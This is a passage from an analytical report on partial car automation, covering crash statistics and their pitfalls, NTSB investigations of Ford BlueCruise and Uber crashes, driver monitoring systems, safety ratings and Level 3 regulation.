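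Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, found in 2021 that claims for damage to other people's property were 8 per cent lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMWs, claims were 13 per cent lower with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25 per cent lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation again brought no measurable further reduction.

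Cicchino later found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, because it used a camera as well as radar. The larger reduction could have come from either feature, so she left BMW rear-end crashes out of her own study. The claims data also do not record the type of road, so many low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on motorways.

The Nissans and BMWs in these studies date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse. Cicchino also reports that an earlier study found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the Super Cruise system. In another study, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on, which might indicate safer driving but is not a measure of crashes.

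### What the manufacturers claim

Several manufacturers do not claim that their systems prevent crashes. General Motors told Claims Journal (*Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024) that Super Cruise "is meant to serve as an enhancement to the driving experience". According to Land Line, a trucking magazine, Nissan states on its web page for ProPILOT Assist that the system "cannot prevent collisions", and BMW promotes comfort and awareness on its page.

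Tesla, by contrast, publishes miles driven per crash as evidence of safety. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as motorways. Two enthusiast websites, Teslarati (2026) and Drive Tesla Canada (*Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, 2026), report the figures Tesla released in February 2026.

| Cars | Miles per major collision |
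|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, without them | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

On these figures, FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average US driver, but only 2.4 times as far as someone driving a Tesla by hand with features such as emergency braking. A "major" collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint, according to a press report reposted in aggregoctt's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment still count.

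Tesla also publishes crash rates for Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Cicchino cites work by Noah Goodall, who adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that the two rates were closer than Tesla had reported.

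### How a comparison can create or hide a difference

A made-up example shows how much such choices matter. Suppose an automated system has no effect at all. With or without it, a new car has one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads. The ratio is realistic, since Cicchino reports that interstates carried 26 per cent of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of the crashes. Drivers do 90 per cent of their automated miles on motorways, but only 25 per cent of their manual ones. The crash rates per million miles are then

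0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.2 with the system, and
0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 without it.

The useless system seems to halve the crash rate. Suppose also that the manual cars are older and crash 1.4 times as often, and that only one crash in four sets off an airbag. The table adds these complications one at a time.

| Comparison | Crashes per million miles with the system | Crashes per million miles without it | Apparent advantage |
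|---|---|---|---|
| New cars on the same roads | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
| The system's miles are mostly on motorways | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 times |
| The manual cars are also older | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 times |
| The system's count includes only airbag crashes | 0.3 | 3.5 | 12 times |

The same choices can hide harm. If the system increased crashes by 50 per cent on every road, its rate in the second row would be 1.8, still well below the manual rate of 2.5. Definitions can also hide a benefit. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60 per cent of crashes that damage only property are not reported to the police. If a manufacturer's cars reported every such crash automatically, while the manual figures came from police records, the system's rate for these crashes would appear 2.5 times as high as the manual rate even if both groups were equally safe.

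Vehicle age distorts Tesla's comparison with the US average. The engineer Philip Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average car in the US figure is more than 12 years old, and he dismisses Tesla's claims as marketing. The comparison with hand-driven Teslas is much fairer because it uses similar cars and the same definition of a crash.

Road type does not seem to explain all of the remaining difference either, if Tesla's figures are right. Its *Article 39*, a web page supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas on each class of road and reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD.

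Drivers still decide when to use FSD on any given road, and they may switch it off in snow or at a junction that worries them. Drivers who use it may also differ from those who do not. Tesla collects and analyses the data itself, so outsiders cannot check either possibility without records of individual trips.

Tesla's baseline has varied too. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports earlier figures of 2.9 million miles per major crash with FSD and 505,000 for the average driver. By February 2026, the figure for the average driver was 660,000. Americans are unlikely to have become that much safer so quickly, so the two sets of figures probably cover different roads or use different methods.

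### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers Level 2 cars and more automated ones. For Level 2, it applies to serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag.

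The regulator can use these reports to spot a dangerous pattern, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone because they do not include the number of miles driven with the system on. A company with many crashes may just have many cars. There is also no matching set of reports for people driving similar cars by hand.

Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes involving their cars. A company whose cars transmit data can learn of a crash within minutes, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum. The company with better data could therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

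Research on driverless cars shows that calculating a crash rate takes more than a count of crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study that began with 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Only 22 per cent were likely to have been serious enough for a police report, the standard the researchers used for human drivers. Waymo accounted for 89 of these and Cruise for 50, but the counts do not show which was safer, because only Waymo's mileage was available. The researchers calculated that Waymo's cars without a driver had a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of humans. Nobody supervises those cars, so the result is not evidence about Level 2.

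Even with a mileage figure, a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers depends on the crash rate assumed for people. Tesla reported 14 crashes in about eight months of its robotaxi service in Austin, where human safety monitors accompanied the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles. Using Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, it calculated that the cars crashed four times as often as people. The rate was eight times as high using an NHTSA estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

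### A convenience or a safety feature?

In March 2026, the NTSB met to discuss the San Antonio crash and another fatal crash involving a Ford in hands-free mode. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that emergency braking had halved rear-end crashes but that the evidence for partial automation was "not as promising". She cited the IIHS and MIT finding that drivers learn to fit other activities between reminders. An Associated Press report on WDBO quotes her as saying that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", a conclusion her prepared text attributes to IIHS.

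She said the IIHS research had demonstrated that partial automation did not lead to lower crash rates. That went further than Cicchino's conclusion that there was no convincing evidence of a benefit, since the study could easily have missed a small one. Her advice to treat the systems as conveniences until better evidence appears is still reasonable, especially since buyers can have emergency braking without partial automation.

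Ford and other manufacturers replied that their systems do not replace the driver, who must be ready to take control at any time. Ford also said that its system monitors drivers to make sure they watch the road. These replies concern who is responsible, not whether the cars crash less. Homendy objected that the advertising encourages people to stop paying attention, and showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

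Tesla's figures challenge Homendy's view more directly, because they cover a newer system for which Tesla claims a large reduction in crashes. They do not contradict the finding that drivers pay less attention. A system that keeps a safe distance and rarely makes mistakes could reduce crashes overall even if its drivers watched the road less.

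## What crash investigations show

Investigators can sometimes find out what a driver was doing before a crash, which crash rates cannot show. The NTSB's report on two fatal Ford crashes in early 2024 is unusually informative about supervision because a camera in each car tracked where the driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in its hands-free mode.

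### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

The Ford that hit the stationary Honda on Interstate 10 was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. The road was straight and had street lighting, and the NTSB calculated that the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The driver of the Chevrolet that had swerved around the Honda saw the collision in her mirror, by her own estimates 5 to 15 seconds after she changed lanes, so the Ford was too far behind for her car to have hidden the Honda until the last moment. Hard braking from 74.7 mph takes about 2.4 seconds, which would have left an attentive driver more than nine seconds to notice the Honda and realise that it was not moving.

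The Ford's *driver monitoring system* uses a camera on the steering column to assess whether the driver is paying attention. It alerted the driver 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. The system then recorded his gaze five times a second until the crash.

| Time before impact | Where the driver was looking | Duration |
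|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Infotainment screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Infotainment screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Infotainment screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver therefore looked at the road for one second out of five. (Elsewhere, the report gives a total of 0.4 seconds, which does not match this list.) By his second glance, it was too late to stop, but he might still have been able to swerve.

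His glances were also too short for him to work out that the Honda was stationary. According to the NTSB, the main sign would have been the Honda's growing apparent size as the Ford approached. Apparent size is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so the Honda grew by only about an eighth (3.6 ÷ 3.2) during the first 0.4-second glance. On a quiet motorway at night, a driver expects the car ahead to be moving, which makes such a cue easier to miss. In an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe that the NTSB cites, people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard, and missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards.

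The driver told police at the scene that he was following directions to a charging station. He said of the crash, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He did keep looking up, so he may have believed this.

The NTSB concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It reached that total by adding the lapses that triggered the two alerts to the four seconds in the table. But the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the lapse that triggered it falls outside the 30 seconds. Investigators also could not establish whether he had been alternating between screen and road before the final five seconds. The evidence that he was distracted just before the crash is strong, but the total time he looked away is uncertain.

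### Philadelphia: speed, alcohol and probably a phone

The second crash happened about a week later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered away.

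The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. Because the road curved, a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away if no other vehicle was in between. The Ford would cover that distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the limit. Hard braking would take up part of that time, leaving a driver just under three seconds to notice and diagnose the hazard at 71 mph, less than half the roughly six and a half seconds available at 45 mph.

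A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Until it swerved, the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver, leaving even less time to see it. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis swerved, because the module that records what BlueCruise detects keeps only the last two seconds before a crash.

| Time before impact | What the Ford's combined radar and camera system registered |
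|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | A moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle |
| 0.4 and 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Last 0.2 s | The system requests a collision warning |

Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5. Investigators do not know whether the warning reached the driver, but it came too late to help.

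The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. It based the estimate on a hospital test taken about three and a half hours later. Another test found THC, the active chemical in cannabis, but could not show when she had used the drug. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph.

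The monitoring system had alerted the driver 26 seconds before the crash for looking away. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking at the road and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the system's photograph from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

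The NTSB concludes that she had "adequate opportunity" to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. This is less certain than in San Antonio. According to the supporting analysis, an attentive driver *at the speed limit* would probably have had enough time. Nobody knows when the Genesis moved, so nobody can say whether a sober, attentive driver doing 71 mph would have had enough.

### How the monitoring system missed both drivers

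BlueCruise's monitoring system defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. If the driver did not respond to the first alert, the system issued more urgent ones and eventually slowed the car. This could deal with a driver who had fallen asleep or become absorbed in a film, but it had two flaws that mattered in these crashes.

First, a single glance ahead lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally restarted the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds out of every five without triggering an alert. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver never looked at the screen for more than 1.6 seconds at a time. The system rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

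Under this rule, drivers count as having regained situation awareness as soon as they look at the road. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that suggests otherwise. When a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none crashed. The participants were driving by hand, so a driver returning from automation might do worse.

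The second flaw was that the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. The camera points up at the driver's face and cannot see an object between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. To test this, investigators put another driver in the same model of car, matched his position to the one in the photograph and had him hold a phone where the Philadelphia driver had apparently held hers. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. It correctly detected when he looked at the dashboard just below the windscreen. The camera could estimate the direction of his gaze but could not determine whether he was looking at something 50 centimetres or 50 metres away.

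The system could not detect drunkenness or drowsiness either. Ford had a separate feature that detected drowsiness from variation in the driver's steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering by hand. Bainbridge would have recognised the irony that automating the steering also removed the evidence the car used to judge whether the driver was fit to supervise.

Ford's approach was still better than many. The NTSB describes camera monitoring as an improvement on systems that only sense small turning forces on the wheel, and notes that two independent organisations had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. The older method could reveal little about the driver. When the NTSB investigated a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, it found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for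 a total of 25 seconds.

### Did the automation cause the inattention?

The NTSB attributes both drivers' distraction at least partly to overreliance, as it did in its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes. The gaze data make this more convincing than many such findings. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circular reasoning has less force here because, in San Antonio, there is separate evidence that the driver was not monitoring the road. He had also owned the car since it was new and driven it more than 11,000 miles.

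Overreliance is a plausible explanation for why he was not monitoring it. He kept returning to the navigation screen after two alerts, and the naturalistic studies found similar habits in other drivers. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, and the investigation could not show how often this driver did so without BlueCruise. A recording of him on a similar trip without automation would be better evidence.

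The role of automation is harder to isolate in the Philadelphia crash, because a drunk driver who is speeding and looking at a phone is dangerous in any car. BlueCruise may have encouraged the driver to use her phone, or kept the car in its lane longer than she could have. The crash does show that the monitoring system allowed this behaviour.

### "No quality defects"

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents", according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*.

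The comment about alcohol obscures an important difference between the crashes. The Ford's driver in Philadelphia had been drinking, but in San Antonio police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. There, the driver of the stationary Honda was drunk, with a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. His drinking cannot explain why the Ford failed to stop. It might explain why he had stopped in the lane, but the NTSB could not determine the reason.

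Ford's statement about defects is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which list "implementation deficiencies" rather than defects, because a car can work exactly as its designers intended and still be badly designed for the person supervising it. Designers of airliner automation had given much the same answer as Ford about pilots who were surprised by it.

The NTSB lists four deficiencies:

- Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise.
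- BlueCruise did not require drivers to use a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit.
- That feature allowed drivers to set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.
- Hands-free driving was available in work zones with reduced speed limits.

Not all of these contributed to the crashes. Emergency braking was switched on in both cars, so the ability to disable it made no difference. The San Antonio driver was only about 5 mph over the limit. The list is more relevant to Philadelphia, where the NTSB infers that the speed feature was off, because it would have held the Ford to 65 mph in the 45 mph zone and the Ford was going faster. No recorder stored the feature's status, and the inference depends on the camera having read the roadworks signs. If the feature had instead used the old 55 mph limit still on the car's map, it would have allowed 75 mph.

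The limits of emergency braking mattered in both crashes. The Mach-E had performed well in safety tests, but when it was built, the tests with a stopped car ahead went no faster than about 50 mph, and some no faster than 25. A good rating therefore gave buyers little information about what would happen at 70 mph in the dark. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, let drivers set a cruising speed of up to 113 mph.

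NHTSA decides whether a car has a safety defect. In *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), it upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es and will also examine how well drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. According to NHTSA, the cruise control begins to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph, slightly lower than the 65 mph in the NTSB's report, and both cars were traveling well above either speed.

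NHTSA had found two other collisions in which a Mach-E with BlueCruise hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object. It also reviewed 2,004 reports of problems without a crash, covering a wider range of Ford models. In some, owners said the cruise control had failed to slow for a vehicle ahead, so that they had to brake hard or the emergency braking intervened. These reports show that drivers can catch this failure, but not what proportion do.

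### A paid supervisor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Unlike the Ford drivers, who were private owners with other things on their minds, the person in the driver's seat was an Uber employee whose job was to supervise the automation. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data.

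| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The software changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". |
| 1.2 s before | The software identifies her as being in the car's path, but a built-in delay of one second prevents it from braking. |
| 0.2 s before | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow. |
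| 0.02 s before | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes. |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross the road outside marked crossings.

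The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down repeatedly during the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The alarm sounded even later, so the system failed without warning her in time.

Uber had removed several other protections. It had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. It had added the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight and inadequate protection against complacency as contributing factors.

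The Tempe crash is evidence against the idea that pay and a clear job description are enough to keep a supervisor attentive. Although one crash cannot show how other operators behaved, it does show how decisions that were each made for a reason can leave one person as the only safeguard. Removing the other safeguards made the system less complex in Perrow's sense but left it entirely dependent on the operator's sustained attention.

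### One flaw in millions of cars

In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covering about 3.2 million cars. It concerns crashes in glare, fog or dust where the car alerted the driver only just before impact. An alert in the last second leaves the driver no time to work out what is wrong, so the driver is in much the same position as if the system had failed silently.

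Poor visibility also makes the driver a less independent backup. Tesla's system relies on cameras, and low sun or thick fog can impair the cameras and the driver's eyes at the same time. In Perrow's terms, this is a common-mode connection between the car and its supervisor.

Shared software may create a similar connection across a whole fleet, though this is an inference from Perrow's theory, since he did not write about fleets of cars. A flaw in how software recognises poor visibility, or a rule such as Ford's about stationary vehicles, can affect every car that has it whenever the same conditions arise. By contrast, one driver's misjudgement of a stopped car does not cause drivers on other roads to make the same mistake. The cars are otherwise largely separate, so a chain reaction like the one at Three Mile Island is unlikely. But their failures are correlated, so a few similar crashes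 may point to a hazard in a very large number of cars. The manufacturer may also be able to correct the problem in all of them with one software update.

In a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, by contrast, the driver overrode the automation by pressing the accelerator, according to preliminary findings. If that is confirmed, the main problem was the driver's intervention rather than a failure to intervene. Designers usually let the pedals overrule the automation because the driver is supposed to have the final say, but this also lets a mistaken press defeat a system that might otherwise have slowed the car. Investigators need the pedal data to tell the two kinds of crash apart, since both may look from the outside like a car that drove itself into an obstacle.

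### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish discusses two of the accidents described earlier, Three Mile Island and Air France 447, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and thereby protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, despite having had limited control over what happened.

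The legal outcome in Tempe resembles Elish's description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome also fits Perrow's warning that organisations blame operators first. But the operator did have some control, since she could have seen Herzberg and braked if she had been watching, as her job required. Elish's idea fits the pilots of flight 447 better, because they were trying to fly the aircraft with misleading information.

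The two Ford drivers also seem to deserve different amounts of blame. The Philadelphia driver chose to drink, speed and probably use a phone, and no reasonable design could excuse all of that. The San Antonio driver was looking at directions on the car's built-in screen, while the monitoring system rated him as attentive. He was still responsible for watching the road, but Ford could foresee that drivers would look at the screen, and it decided how little attention the car would require.

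In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the "probable cause" and listed the car's shortcomings as contributing factors. This may lead readers to see the design as secondary, although most of the report's recommendations concern design and regulation. A driver's failure and a manufacturer's failure can each be necessary for a crash, in which case correcting either would have prevented it.

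In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

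Tesla blamed the driver and contested the verdict after the trial. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held partly responsible for a crash even when the driver admits being distracted and was pressing the accelerator. It does not establish that Autopilot was defective in other crashes, and another jury might divide the responsibility differently.

### Missing records and missing crashes

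Investigators could reconstruct the Ford crashes only because Ford had chosen to record data that no US rule required. Even so, the evidence had large gaps. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the forward camera's images and the sensors' detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. A separate programme that sent driving data to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. Neither Ford driver gave the NTSB an interview.

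Investigators also depended on the company whose product they were examining. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt much of the data, using a special tool from the supplier of the monitoring system. The NTSB said that without this help, neither its staff nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

These records are much better at showing how supervision failed than how often it fails. Fatal crashes are a small and unusual sample, and they exclude every driver who looked up in time. NHTSA's four collisions among 129,222 cars do not give a rate either, because the mileage driven with the system on is missing.

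Many crashes may also be missing from the federal reports. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's drivers may use automation more, but its cars also transmit crash data automatically, which is how Tesla learned of 83 per cent of the crashes it reported. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators asked it for details.

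## What tests of the remedies show

Changes such as stricter monitoring, a lower speed or software that stops the car by itself might have saved lives in the Ford crashes. Remedies can keep the driver attentive, allow more time to react, change how much of the steering the driver does, or remove the need for a driver. Researchers have tested alerts and shared steering in experiments. The evidence on Level 3 and driverless cars comes mainly from companies' experience of selling or running them.

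### Keeping the driver attentive

A monitoring camera usually sits on the steering column or near the mirror and uses infrared light so it works at night. Software finds the driver's face, estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the instruments or the centre screen. It then applies a timing rule to detect when the driver has looked at the wrong zone for too long.

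The rule for when to alert the driver matters as much as the camera. Ford's five-second timer restarted after a brief glance at the road. The Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström designed an alternative, AttenD, which gives an attentive driver a two-second buffer. Looking away drains the buffer in real time, and looking back refills it at the same rate after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The system alerts the driver when the buffer is empty.

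In the San Antonio crash, Ford's last alert came 8 seconds before impact, after the driver had looked away for five seconds. AttenD would have alerted him after about two seconds, or about 11 seconds before impact, soon after the stationary Honda came into view. If he had begun the last five seconds with a full buffer, his first look at the screen would have cut it to 0.6 seconds, and his 0.4-second glance at the road would have raised it only to 0.9. The next alert would have come 2.3 seconds before impact, too late to stop but perhaps not too late to swerve. However, he went back to the screen after two of Ford's alerts, so he might have ignored AttenD's too.

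A stricter rule also produces more false alarms. Suppose a system checks the driver every ten seconds and wrongly flags an attentive driver one time in a hundred. In an hour with two real lapses, it would issue three or four false alerts and at most two correct ones. Drivers who get mostly false alerts may learn to ignore every alert, much as control room operators silence an alarm that goes off too often.

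Most systems, including Tesla's, escalate their alerts if the driver does not respond, and some eventually lock the driver out of the automation. The prospect of losing the automation gives drivers a reason to respond earlier, but the evidence for this from the month-long Tesla study comes mostly from one driver.

IIHS, one of two organisations that test these safeguards and publish ratings, released its first ratings in March 2024. For top marks, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, issue two kinds of alert within about 15 seconds, and add a third kind or begin slowing the car within about 20. It also must not work when the driver's seat belt is undone or emergency braking is off. Of the 14 systems tested, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. BlueCruise came close to meeting the monitoring requirements, but its overall rating was poor.

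The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes crash-test ratings, scores how much a system helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower score limits the result, so strong assistance cannot make up for weak engagement. In 2020 Tesla's Autopilot scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, and Euro NCAP rated it "moderate". Euro NCAP's monitoring tests also cover repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. The San Antonio driver would probably have exceeded that limit. The NTSB describes both organisations' protocols as more stringent and wants the United States to set its own performance requirements.

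Both organisations test whether the equipment issues alerts, not whether drivers crash less. On the Volvo test track, more than a quarter of the drivers who received reminders still hit the obstacle, many of them while looking straight at it. Measuring where drivers look with a camera does not establish whether they understand that the car will not brake.

Monitoring can also miss cases that should be much easier to detect, such as a sleeping driver. In September 2026, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films cannot show how often the system misses sleeping drivers, because nobody counted the ones it woke.

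### Giving the driver more time

A Level 3 car has to give the driver time to return to driving from another activity. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane must do this. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and the current version allows up to 130 km/h.

The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", before a planned event such as a motorway exit, and for unplanned ones such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. When the request begins, the car must switch off any film or game on its own screens. It must also run the wipers, lights and demister as needed so the driver can see out.

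If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, and should brake at no more than about 4 m/s². The table shows how far a car travels if nobody responds and it stops at that rate.

| Speed | Distance in the 10 seconds after the request | Distance while stopping | Total distance | Total time |
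|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

At 130 km/h the car can cover more than half a kilometre before the driver takes over, which is probably further than its sensors can reliably recognise an obstacle. The car therefore has to handle anything that appears in that distance. The regulation requires it to keep driving safely until the driver takes over, and to make an emergency manoeuvre when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent a collision. This follows Bainbridge's rule that failures too fast for people to handle need a reliable automatic response. The driver takes over when the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, but the driver is not expected to save it from a sudden hazard.

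This arrangement works only if the car detects its own limits in time, because the ten-second countdown cannot start until it does. NHTSA is investigating late alerts in Tesla's FSD. In the nine crashes under review, the software did not detect that visibility was poor, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA found failures both before and after updates.

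The Level 3 systems that reached buyers had tight limits. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. In Germany it eventually ran at up to 95 km/h. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only in slow traffic on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, and cost about €6,000.

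Both companies have now dropped Level 3 from their newest flagship saloons. BMW offered its system from 2024 to mid-2026, according to the Czech site Auto.cz (*BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*). Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in 2025 but shelved it before selling any car with it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*, 2026). China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing.

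The companies cite cost and weak demand. A Level 3 car must stay under control for several seconds after a fault, so Drive Pilot had duplicate steering, brakes and power supply. A Level 2 car can have less duplication because the driver is the backup. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the limit of its Level 3 system, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once. Buyers therefore got more useful automation with Level 2, but had the harder job of supervising it.

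This experience shows that Level 3 was difficult to sell but provides little evidence about its safety. With few buyers, short approved stretches and low speeds, these cars have probably not driven far enough to show how often people miss a real takeover request.

### Keeping the driver acting

A third approach avoids the handover by having the driver and the automation steer together. In *haptic shared control*, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel, guiding it towards the path the automation has chosen. The driver feels the force and can overrule it by pushing harder.

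*Sharing Control With Haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012) tested haptic steering guidance on curves with 42 people in a driving simulator. With the guidance, their largest deviation from the path was 11 per cent smaller than when they steered alone, and they corrected the wheel about 16 per cent less often. Full automation reduced the largest deviation by 35 per cent, so shared control was less precise, but it kept drivers involved in steering instead of only supervising.

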